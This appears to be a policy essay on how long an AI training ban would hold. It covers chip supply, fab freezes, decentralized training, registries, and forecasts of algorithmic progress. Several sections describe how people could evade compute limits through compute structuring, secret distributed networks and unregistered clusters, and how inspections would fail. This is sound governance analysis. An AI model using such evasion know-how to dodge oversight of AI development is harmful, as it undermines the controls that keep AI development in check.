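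Stopping HBM production wouldn't end AI chip production. Designers could instead use the memory in gaming cards, which is slower but cheaper. China also has a separate supply chain, where Huawei made roughly 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025 despite American export controls. Any restriction on production would have to include China, or Huawei would take over the market.

### Tracking, freezing or dismantling

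A government that wants to maintain a ban has three broad options for the chip industry. The estimates below cover only hardware prices. None of the options changes what a developer can train within a limit of 10^24 FLOP, since that depends on algorithms.

| Option | Effect on the ban | Cost to ordinary computing | Time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let chips improve and track them | A given capacity becomes ten times cheaper in about 6 years | None | None needed |
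| Freeze the manufacturing process | The same fall could take nearly 30 years if AI chip designs are frozen too | Phones and PCs improve more slowly | Perhaps 2 or 3 years to the next process |
| Dismantle advanced production | New computing could cost up to 37 times as much | Severe | At least several years, possibly decades |

Tracking chips costs the least of the options and is the easiest to reverse. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry of AI chips and advise governments to periodically review which technologies they control. Tracking does not slow the fall in chip prices, though, and it gets harder as prices fall because the registry has to cover more owners, each with less to lose.

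Under a manufacturing freeze, factories could keep making chips but couldn't introduce a finer process. Hardware would still get cheaper, because a lot of progress comes from better chip design. A freeze on manufacturing alone wouldn't have prevented the gain from Nvidia's H100 to Blackwell, for example. Nvidia built both on much the same process and is moving to a finer one only with Rubin, the next generation. Yet by late 2025, a dollar spent on a GB200, which uses Blackwell chips, bought 76% more performance than one spent on an H100.

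Governments would therefore also have to freeze the design of AI chips, which MIRI's draft tries to do by restricting chip research. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of noticing a large design project. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains that designing a leading chip takes a year or longer and that companies like Nvidia and AMD employ tens of thousands of people.

The price of the H100 gives some idea of what would happen if chip designs and manufacturing processes were both frozen. The H100's design and process stayed the same between early 2023 and late 2025, but its performance per dollar still rose by 25% after inflation, or about 8% a year. At that rate, the price of computing would take nearly thirty years to fall tenfold. A freeze probably couldn't slow the fall more than that, and prices would fall faster if sellers' margins collapsed too, which they might.

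Even a complete freeze on hardware prices would add little time to a ban unless governments also slowed research on algorithms. Suppose a forbidden capability costs a thousand times more than a small group can afford. If algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware performance per dollar improves 1.49× a year, the group could afford it in 4.6 years. Freezing hardware prices would extend that to 6.3 years. If algorithms improved only 1.5× a year, the freeze would extend the time from 8.6 years to 17.

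Some supporters of a halt propose going further by destroying the advanced fabs, the EUV machines and the equipment that makes those machines, and dispersing the engineers so that their knowledge is lost. They expect modest damage outside AI, apart from a stock market crash and the cost of compensating the companies. That is hard to believe, because in Epoch's data only about a tenth of advanced wafers went to the four designers' AI chips. The rest went to other products, including phones, PCs and networking equipment.

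The benefit is also smaller than one might expect from so much destruction. Nvidia's GB300 does about 37 times as much computing per dollar as its P100 did in 2016. If dismantling returned manufacturers to the chips of 2016, new computing would cost 37 times as much, and algorithms improving at 3× a year would cancel that out in a little over three years. The actual setback would be smaller, because designers could adapt modern chip designs to old manufacturing processes. Chips already sold would keep working unless governments dealt with them separately.

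Nobody has deliberately dismantled an industry like this, so any estimate of how long rebuilding would take is partly a guess. The memory shortage gives a minimum. SK Hynix has the engineers, the designs and customers who have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines, but Epoch expects HBM to remain scarce through 2027. An industry that had lost its machines and the people who knew how to build them would need far longer. That delay is the main reason to dismantle the industry, but it would also give an advantage to any country that had secretly kept some production going.

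### Could a society simply stop improving chips?

People who oppose long bans often argue that such bans must end in mass surveillance, because chips will improve until a home computer can train something dangerous, and governments will then have to watch what everyone does with theirs. Some supporters of a ban reply that if another decade of progress would force a choice between surveillance and catastrophe, governments could stop the progress first, since better chips come from factories that they can see and regulate. Governments could then use the time to develop hardware that protects privacy but blocks dangerous training.

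Sceptics answer that demand for better chips would survive a ban on AI, because matrix arithmetic has many other uses. Graphics processors were doing it for games and scientific computing before the AI boom, and in June 2025 the world's top five supercomputers all used them. On this view, almost any serious computer cluster in fifteen years, including a film studio's rendering cluster, will be able to train better models than today's best.

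The sceptics are right that phone and PC makers buy enough advanced wafers to keep paying for better processes even if every AI company closed. But so few companies know how to make better chips that governments could enforce a freeze despite this demand, for as long as the countries that host those companies agreed. The difficulty is political, because the public would have to accept slower progress in its phones and computers, year after year, to prevent something that hadn't happened.

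Governments might reduce the harm to other users by freezing only the kinds of arithmetic that AI uses most. Scientific simulations often need very precise 64-bit numbers, while AI developers have moved towards 4 and 8 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia gave 64-bit performance a lower priority, so that it doubled only every 2 to 3.8 years. A regulator could let chipmakers catch up on 64-bit performance while holding low-precision matrix units at their present speed. Scientists would lose little, but gamers would lose more, because Nvidia now relies on AI software to raise frame rates, which it can no longer do cheaply through better hardware.

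## Training spread across many sites

Freezing hardware progress wouldn't stop people from pooling chips they already have. MIRI's cluster limit is safe only if many unregistered clusters can't be used together to train one large model. Until a few years ago they couldn't be, but researchers have since greatly reduced the data that chips must exchange during training, and several startups have trained models over ordinary internet connections.

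### Why large training runs have needed one site

A single chip would take far too long to train a leading model, so developers divide the work among thousands. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s. The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism, in which several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different examples. Each group calculates a gradient, which shows how to adjust every parameter to reduce the error on its own examples. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so the copies stay identical. A large run can repeat this process hundreds of thousands of times.

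A gradient is about as large as the model itself, so every exchange moves a lot of data. Developers also split each copy among many chips, which pass intermediate results to one another even more often. To support this, chips in the same machine exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and separate machines in a data center exchange tens, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026). A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, thousands of times slower. At that speed, ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

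A failure in one group also delays the others, because none can start the next step until all have finished the last one. Meta's run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, even though Meta controlled all the chips. Training on a network of strangers' computers would be interrupted far more often.

### Exchanging less data

DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets the copies drift apart for a while before merging them. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) sets out the procedure. Every site starts with the same model and trains its own copy on its own share of the data, without contacting the others. After a fixed number of steps, each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, and the sites average the differences:

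Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

Here M is the number of sites, θ_start the parameters they all began with, and θ_m the parameters that site m ended with. The sites treat Δ as one large gradient. They use it to adjust the starting model, carrying over some momentum from earlier adjustments, and begin the next round from the result. Douillard and colleagues trained with up to 500 steps between exchanges, which cut the data sent by a factor of 500 with only a small loss in performance.

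Later methods also reduce the amount of data sent each time. Sites round the numbers they exchange to a few bits, send only the largest changes, and save the rest for later rounds. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in pieces while training continues, so the chips are idle for less time.

Merging copies of a model that have drifted apart wastes some of the training, and the waste grows with the number of copies. Going from one copy to eight is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates this trend to 10,000 copies and estimates a sixfold reduction. That would be a serious disadvantage for a company in a race, but it gives a ban little protection. If algorithms improve 3× a year, they make up for the loss in about 20 months.

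DiLoCo also needs a lot of memory because every site has to store the whole model and the statistics that the training procedure keeps for each parameter. Sites that save unsent changes need more memory for those. Avraham and colleagues avoid this by splitting the model into stages, so that each machine holds only one. The machines then have to pass intermediate results over the internet constantly, which became practical only after researchers compressed those results about a hundredfold.

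Chip failures give large AI companies their own reason to work on such methods. Google DeepMind simulated a training run on 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year. Ordinary training did useful work 40% of the time, even when it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Splitting the chips into sixteen loosely connected groups raised this to 86%. A ban would remove this motive, since nobody could legally train at that scale, but the published methods would remain.

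### The largest runs so far

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest publicly known decentralized run, which trained a model of the same name with about 20 participants at a time. In each round the participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, an earlier run by the startup Prime Intellect, the figure was about 82%. Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B, a smaller model than either of these, mostly on consumer graphics cards.

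| Run | Hardware | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 14 sites with eight H100s each | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | About 20 sites with at least eight B200s each | 72 billion | 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer cards | 8.6 billion | 3 × 10^22 FLOP |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data center in 2023 on nearly twice as much text. It does slightly better on a broad test of knowledge and somewhat worse on several tests of common sense. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes it as a model people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024. The same blockchain network has since turned to a contest between participants who train separately. According to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic I*, they spent 70 days in mid-2026 trying to improve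 a model of only 10 billion parameters, each starting from the current best version.

Decentralized training runs are far smaller than the largest centralized ones. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B. In December 2025 it estimated that the compute used in decentralized runs had grown about 20× a year since 2020, compared with 5× for leading models. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in five and a half years.

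Epoch AI doesn't expect that to happen this decade, because the organizers would struggle to gather enough chips. It estimates what they could gather by comparison with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, and with the Bitcoin network. A network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. One with as much money invested as Bitcoin could reach 3 × 10^27. Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that the present growth could last another three to six years.

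Recent growth looks slower than 20× a year. Training compute rose about eightfold from INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, which is roughly 5× a year and no faster than growth at the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but there is no sign in them that the gap with the frontier is closing.

For a ban, the relevant comparison is with the training limit rather than the frontier. Covenant-72B used about half of the 10^24 FLOP that the MIRI draft allows, so a run slightly more than twice as large would exceed the limit. The Folding@home comparison implies a run twenty times the limit. Open projects probably wouldn't get that far under a ban, because they recruit publicly and many participants join for payment. A secret project could use the same methods, but it would have to obtain its own chips.

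### Company networks, small sites and home computers

A company can link its own data centers without using the public internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examines a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 American sites, connected by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber-optic cable. It estimates that training would take at most 5% longer than on one campus, and that the cable would add less than 1% to the construction cost. Google has already split training between nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested it between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Companies still prefer single campuses, which are simpler to run. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

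An enforcer can deal with a company network fairly easily. Each site in Epoch AI's example would draw at least 300 megawatts, far too much to overlook, and the cables would need permits. The enforcer just has to add up the compute used at all the sites instead of judging each one separately.

Small sites with AI chips are much harder to police than large data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors could concentrate on large data centers if there were no distributed training. Once people can pool smaller clusters, inspectors have to monitor those too. Covenant-72B shows that about 20 sites are enough for a training run near the MIRI limit. Each site had eight B200s, equivalent to about 18 H100s, which is slightly over the draft's cluster limit, so all of them would have had to register.

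A registry of AI chips would not cover home computers. The Pluralis-8B run sustained 63% of the efficiency of a centralized run on H100s while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Its compute was far below MIRI's training limit but enough to need approval under the draft. To prevent such runs by controlling hardware, governments would have to restrict machines that people own for other purposes. A frontier-sized run would need a great many of these machines. But a project that recruits hundreds of strangers is easy to discover, because investigators can join it too.

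### Proliferation, shutdown and compute structuring

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call a company's network "distributed" and a community's network "decentralised", because the two raise different problems. Distributed training mostly helps the leading companies get around electricity shortages. Decentralised training lets more people build and own capable models, which makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for them.

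Kryś and colleagues expect post-training to be especially easy to spread across sites. In reinforcement learning, many machines only generate answers for scoring, so they can work for some time with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by post-training an existing open-weight model with answers from more than 800 machines. INTELLECT-2 seems to be worse than the original, and Kryś and colleagues can't tell whether decentralization was the cause. Even so, MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP is a fifth of the compute used to train Covenant-72B, so a network could exceed it well before reaching the main training limit.

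Another danger is that nobody could switch off a decentralized model. Running an open-weight model for many users normally takes a cluster, which a government can find and close. A network whose members coordinate directly has no central site to close, whether it is training a model or running one. Kryś and colleagues note that no training network had become fully decentralized by 2025. The runs of 2026 still had central points. Every machine in Pluralis's run had to join through a service the company operated, which issued short-lived credentials, so Pluralis could expel a participant by refusing to renew them. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company. A government could have ordered either company to stop providing its service.

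Kryś and colleagues also warn of compute structuring, in which someone splits a training run among several cloud providers so that no part reaches the reporting threshold. The term comes from banking, where structuring means splitting deposits to avoid reports to the authorities. Each provider sees only its own part of the run, so detection depends on providers sharing information about their customers.

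They still treat compute as important, since low-communication training changes where the chips can be but doesn't reduce the number needed. They also see benefits in this kind of training, such as using private data without collecting it in one place and reducing the power of a few large companies. A ban would prevent some of these benefits.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic, warning that within a decade governments could become unable to detect frontier training if distributed methods keep improving. It also discusses Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so controlling it would mean controlling all networked computers. That may be true of home computers, but it overstates the problem for AI chips, which come from a few manufacturers and can be tracked from the factory.

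### Adding memory to the cluster limit

MIRI concedes in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that the draft's ban on linking small clusters was hard to enforce, because any cluster's owner could deny taking part in a larger run. MIRI also found through modeling that limits on cluster size alone do not prevent large decentralized runs.

In April 2026 MIRI therefore added a memory limit. Scher and colleagues would now require registration of any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing capacity or accelerator memory (the memory attached to its AI chips). Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Few households would be affected, since it would take more than a hundred RTX 5070 gaming cards to exceed that amount.

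Memory is a useful second measure because it limits the size of the model a site can hold. A developer with slow chips can train for longer, but waiting won't help if the model doesn't fit. Chips of the same speed can have different amounts of memory, so a limit on speed alone does not reliably limit model size at each site. Inspectors can check memory without seeing what the chips are doing, because manufacturers build a fixed amount into each one. MIRI expects the new rule to make a secret network much larger and more expensive, and therefore easier to find.

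The rule works best against methods like DiLoCo, which need a full copy of the model at every site. It is less effective against networks that split the model across sites, although those networks have to communicate more. Better algorithms will also weaken the rule, because they will let smaller models reach the same capability.

### Registries, whistleblowers and inspections

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) recommends combining the two cluster limits with chip tracking, whistleblowing and forensic accounting. MIRI's safeguards also include short-notice inspections. MIRI thinks it highly unlikely that a secret network could escape all of these measures.

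A chip registry is probably the most valuable safeguard, because it works even if nobody detects the training. If governments know where nearly all AI chips are, a secret project can collect only a few. The registry's success depends on how many chips governments find at the start and whether every country that makes new ones takes part.

Whistleblowers are more likely to come forward when a project needs many people, and every site needs people to install and repair its machines. MIRI's draft also protects those who report illegal work. The risk of being reported is a strong deterrent for a company with ordinary employees. It is weaker against a government that can use soldiers or intelligence staff and threaten their families, and governments are best able to pay for a large secret network.

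Inspections are the weakest of the three safeguards when inspectors have no other information. Each small site looks legal by itself, and low-communication training produces less suspicious network traffic. Inspectors do much better with a tip from an employee or a registry that shows chips are missing. The safeguards therefore depend on one another, and a poor registry would weaken inspections too.

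All of these measures also weaken as algorithms improve, because a project can then use fewer sites and fewer unregistered chips, and has fewer people who might report it.

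## How far the ban itself slows algorithmic progress

Algorithms would probably improve more slowly under a ban. The historical rate of about 3× a year comes from a period when AI companies bought many more chips every year, hired more researchers and often published their methods. A ban would stop large experiments, and investors would have little reason to fund research on models that nobody is allowed to build. Gundlach and colleagues also found that some gains are large only in large training runs, so a ban would remove those gains. How much progress slows depends on how much AI research relies on experiments, and on whether existing AI systems can make up for the people and chips lost to the ban.

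### Freezing compute in 2027 or 2029

In 2026 a forecaster at the AI Futures Project used the organization's model to calculate what would happen if AI companies' computing power stopped growing. The model simulates how chips, human researchers and AI systems together advance AI. Its main milestone is automated coding, which the organization defines as the point when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI.

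| Growth in compute | Automated coding arrives | Time from then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |

The 2027 freeze lengthens the wait from three years to twelve, so progress is a quarter as fast. The 2029 freeze lengthens it only from about 1.2 years to 2.2.

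The factor of four comes from changes in what the model calls research effort, which combines labor with experiment compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. The forecasters estimate from interviews and surveys that 10× more experiment compute produces 2.5× more research effort. Experiment compute now grows about 3× a year, and they expect that to slow to 2× by 2030. Each year's growth in experiment compute therefore multiplies research effort by between 2.5^(log₁₀ 2) and 2.5^(log₁₀ 3), or about 1.3 to 1.55.

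Labor contributes less. The calculation assumes that 100× more of it would triple research effort. The human workforce grows 1.5× to 2× a year, which multiplies research effort by only 1.1 to 1.2. Taking 1.4 for compute and 1.15 for labor, the share of growth that comes from compute is:

log 1.4 / (log 1.4 + log 1.15) ≈ 0.7

If experiment compute stops growing, research effort grows only 30% as fast as before. Algorithmic progress slows toward 30% of its old rate gradually, because the company still has all its chips and at first lacks only the few it would have added that month. Over the first twelve years, the rate averages about half of what it would have been. Training runs have also stopped growing, which directly removes roughly half of all progress. The other half continues at about half speed, so overall progress averages about a quarter of its original pace.

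This is also why a late freeze does so little. The shortfall has hardly any time to build up before automated coding arrives, and companies keep two more years' worth of new chips.

The 2030 baseline is out of date. It reflects the views of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, and the project has since moved his median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. A freeze in January 2027 would therefore come about as late relative to the forecast as the 2029 freeze did in the original calculation, so the smaller delay is the better estimate.

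A ban would cut compute as well as freeze it. A related calculation with the same model assumes that a company's research and training compute falls tenfold and stays there. AI would then take about six times as long to get from one level of capability to another as it would under a freeze, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The cut reduces the company's research effort by a factor of 2.5, and with less training hardware, the company also needs better algorithms to reach the same capability. The slowdown would be only 2.5× if ideas never got harder to find, and would approach 10× if they quickly got much harder. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is a much deeper cut for the largest developers, since it is about a five-hundredth of what Grok 4 used.

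### Other forecasts of slower compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, gives compute even more weight. It assumes that algorithms improve according to a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experiment compute. The constant β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ describes how much additional experiments help. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore eventually halves the growth rates of both algorithmic efficiency and the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Using OpenAI's spending projections, Whitfill and his coauthors forecast that AI would manage month-long software tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. Those dates extend a trend that ended in 2025,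 and AI has improved faster since, so the proportions are more useful than the years.

The same equation implies that if experiment compute stays constant, algorithms keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. After twice as many years, the annual gain is about half as large. If this is right, projecting a constant yearly rate through decades of a ban overstates how fast the ban weakens. However, the equation leaves out research labor, so it can't be used to predict what happens if AI systems supply a great deal of it.

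In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that their proposal, which is less drastic than the ban, would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration in which AI improves AI) by about a year if it started in January 2027. Companies would use at most 15% of their compute to make AI more capable, compared with 64% in the paper's example of a company today. Larsen and Dean regard the delay as time to negotiate something more durable.

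### How many past discoveries needed large experiments

All of these forecasts treat experiment compute as a single quantity, but many of the most valuable discoveries needed very little of it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the compute used in the original publication's experiments and, where he could, worked out the speed of the hardware they ran on. He then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under various limits.

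Barnett, who works at MIRI, studied algorithmic innovations and found that about half could have been developed under a limit of 8 H100s. About half could also have been developed with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A quarter needed negligible compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so nobody had to train a whole model to check them. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

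The limits in MIRI's draft are looser than the ones Barnett tested, and they would have stopped fewer innovations. In Barnett's data, 24 of the 36 innovations used less than 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft starts to require approval, and none reached 10^24. Of the 23 innovations for which he has hardware figures, 15 fit on 16 H100s. The other eight were all ways of making very large training runs practical, which people under a ban would hardly need. The transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight Nvidia P100s. A legal cluster of 16 H100s running at half speed could repeat all of the experiments behind it in under 90 minutes.

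Among algorithmic innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the total compute per innovation grew about 2.5× a year, and the hardware capacity used grew about 2.1×. If that continues to 2028, a typical one will take around 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and MIRI's limits would stop many of them. But researchers may have used more compute because they had more. Barnett points out that people with few chips would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. They would also look for methods that work well with little compute, and those discoveries would weaken a ban most.

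His totals leave out failed experiments and the later work that tested whether ideas worked at scale, which is probably the biggest gap in the study. Meta and DeepSeek chose these 36 innovations from a much larger literature, and they could test them on large models before relying on them. A researcher with only a legal cluster would have to choose among hundreds of ideas without such tests.

DeepSeek-V3 is the closest thing to a real test of how a chip shortage affects algorithmic progress, because American export controls limited DeepSeek's access to the best chips. According to Epoch AI, the model's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million on faster chips for Llama 3.1 405B. The shortage didn't stop DeepSeek from finding better methods. But the most useful methods work best at large scale, and in Barnett's data the experiments behind two of them used more than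 10^23 FLOP each. DeepSeek was short of chips only compared with its American rivals, so its success is weak evidence of what a group with sixteen H100s could do.

### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Suppose a ban takes away most experiment compute but leaves plenty of researchers, human or artificial. If they can compensate by thinking harder about which experiments to run, the ban slows progress much less. Economists usually describe this kind of trade-off with the following formula:

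Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of algorithmic progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labor, all relative to today. The constant α is the weight on compute, often set to one half. The key parameter, ρ, describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, compute is a bottleneck, and Y can't rise above α^(1/ρ) × K even with unlimited labor.

Researchers at Epoch AI have argued that ρ might be about −0.4, as in American manufacturing. At that value, AI research could never go more than about six times as fast as today without more chips. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson instead puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, which would allow a speed-up of at least 30 times.

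The debate is about whether AI could improve itself explosively on today's chips, but the formula also applies to a ban. Because the ceiling is proportional to K, cutting compute lowers it by the same factor:

| ρ | Highest possible speed with today's compute | With 1% of today's compute |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 6× today's | 0.06× |
| −0.2 | 30× | 0.3× |
| −0.1 | 1,000× | 10× |
| 0 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

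Even if Davidson's range is right, a hundredfold cut in compute might hold an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers to a third of today's speed, or might not slow them at all.

Davidson thinks compute is a weak bottleneck, for several reasons. The economic estimates come from industries where the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, and he thinks it is "truly heroic" to extend them over many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers rather than smarter ones. In AI research, smarter researchers could design better experiments and stop the hopeless ones early. As algorithms become more efficient, each experiment also needs less compute, so the same chips can run more of them.

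Sceptics reply that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest models, and that better algorithms don't let researchers run more of them. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world had enough chips to run fell over the past decade, because training runs grew much faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, growing training runs produced much of the measured progress, so the invention of better algorithms could have slowed without anyone noticing.

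Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the question with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, so they measured how strongly the companies shifted towards chips. The result is an elasticity of substitution, σ, which is above 1 if the inputs replace each other easily and below 1 if each needs the other. (It relates to ρ by ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.)

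Whitfill and Wu estimated that the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is 2.58, which means that labor replaces compute easily. When they counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute, their estimate was indistinguishable from zero, which means that labor can't replace such experiments at all. We can't tell from the data which version is right, because there are only 27 observations and they had to assume that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training.

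The second version may not be good news for a ban, because a ban shrinks the largest legal model as well as the supply of compute. If the ban caps training at 10^24 FLOP, an experiment near that size would take little compute by today's standards, and a lab with access to a registered data center could run many. An unregistered cluster would be far too slow to do this. The benefit to the ban therefore depends on what inspectors approve inside the registered facilities.

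Economists still haven't resolved the dispute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments as one of several possible bottlenecks, alongside human labor and compute for training and inference. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves the experiment bottleneck for future research.

### Research by AI systems that already exist

A ban on training doesn't remove the models that companies have already trained. Human researchers might leave the field once funding ran out, but AI systems could continue their work for the cost of inference. Some of this work would happen outside registered facilities. Sixteen H100s have enough memory for several copies of gpt-oss-120B, and stronger open-weight models exist.

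Existing models already do a lot of this work. METR estimates that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli 2026) argues that the share is below 50%, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. It uses a simple model in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Ten times as much compute then multiplies progress by 2.8, close to the 2.5× that the AI Futures Project got from its surveys.

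In Tadepalli's model, a hundredfold cut in compute slows progress by a factor of eight, and making up the loss takes about 43 times as much labor. No government could secretly hire 43 times as many human experts. Running that many AI researchers is more plausible, but they would take up chips that are also needed for experiments. As long as chips remain scarce, this limits how much AI researchers can make up for the lost compute.

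Governments could also restrict which models people may use for AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo think that limiting research compute slows progress immediately, while keeping the strongest models out of research has more effect in the long term. They would do both if politics allowed. A training ban achieves part of the long-term effect, because no stronger models arrive to do the research. But researchers could still use the strongest models from before the ban unless the law separately restricts research.

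A recent decision by Anthropic shows how little a halt to training achieves while research continues. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates from the AI Futures Project's modeling that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the modeled figure is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers kept working, so the model they start in January can use everything they learn in the meantime.

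Restricting AI labor seems to slow progress more than pausing training does. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Even the two-week delay is longer than the one gained from six weeks without a training run, though all of these delays are tiny compared with the decades a ban might need.

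### The rates MIRI assumes under a treaty

For its 2026 modeling, MIRI had to choose rates of progress under its draft treaty. The treaty is meant to stop research on AI algorithms and hardware completely, but Rahman thinks a partial reduction is more realistic. After corresponding with Scher and colleagues, he assumed that each year software would improve by 50%, hardware would improve by 6%, and investment would grow by 3%, in line with the economy. At these rates, a secret developer's effective computing power would grow about 1.6× a year.

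The assumed software rate of 1.5× a year agrees fairly well with the freeze calculation. If algorithmic efficiency would otherwise grow 3× a year, it would grow about 1.7× a year at half speed and about 1.4× at 30% of normal speed. The actual rate would be higher than 1.5× if AI systems replace most of the missing researchers, and lower if nothing can substitute for experiments.

Hardware growth of 6% a year requires a nearly total freeze, since it is slightly below the 8% a year by which the H100's price-performance improved with no change to the chip. The investment figure is reasonable as an average over many small offenders, but a government that cheated could multiply its secret budget by ten in a year.

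For software, 1.5× is a reasonable assumption only if the ban restricts training, experiments, and the use of AI in research. If it limits only the size of training runs, most of the work in Barnett's catalog would still be legal, existing models could help with it, and 3× would be the safer assumption.

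## Calculating how long a fixed limit holds

Once an enforcer has an estimate of how fast algorithms improve, working out how long a training limit lasts takes one line of arithmetic. Let F be the FLOP that training a superintelligence would take with today's methods, K the training limit, and g the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year. After t years a developer needs only F/g^t. The limit fails when that falls to K, which happens after:

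t = ln(F/K) / ln(g)

MIRI's limit sets K at 10^24 FLOP. Suppose F is 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, it will be about 3 × 10^26 FLOP after one year and 10^26 after two, and it will fall below the limit after about 6.3 years. The table shows how many years the limit holds for other values.

| Algorithmic progress per year | F = 10^25 | F = 10^27 | F = 10^30 |
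|---|---|---|---|
| 10× (high rate) | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 3× (historical rate) | 2 | 6 | 13 |
| 1.5× (MIRI's assumption under a treaty) | 6 | 17 | 34 |
| 1.1× (research almost stops) | 24 | 72 | 145 |

Slowing research so that algorithms become 1.5× more efficient each year instead of 3× makes any limit last 2.7 times as long. Raising F from 10^27 to 10^30 only doubles the time. Hardware prices don't appear in the formula because the law limits the number of operations, regardless of their cost.

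A sudden algorithmic advance would also shorten the long durations in the bottom rows the most. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by 7.2×. Another invention with the same effect would shorten the time the limit holds by 1.8 years if algorithms otherwise improved 3× a year, by 5 years at 1.5× a year, and by 21 years at 1.1× a year.

### One gaming card for a year

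The same formula gives the date when a home computer becomes dangerous, if K stands for the amount of computation the computer can do instead of the amount the law allows. A good gaming card performs about 10^14 FLOP per second, a tenth of what an H100 does, which adds up to about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. That is below the 10^22 FLOP at which the MIRI draft starts requiring approval, so the card's owner wouldn't have to tell anyone.

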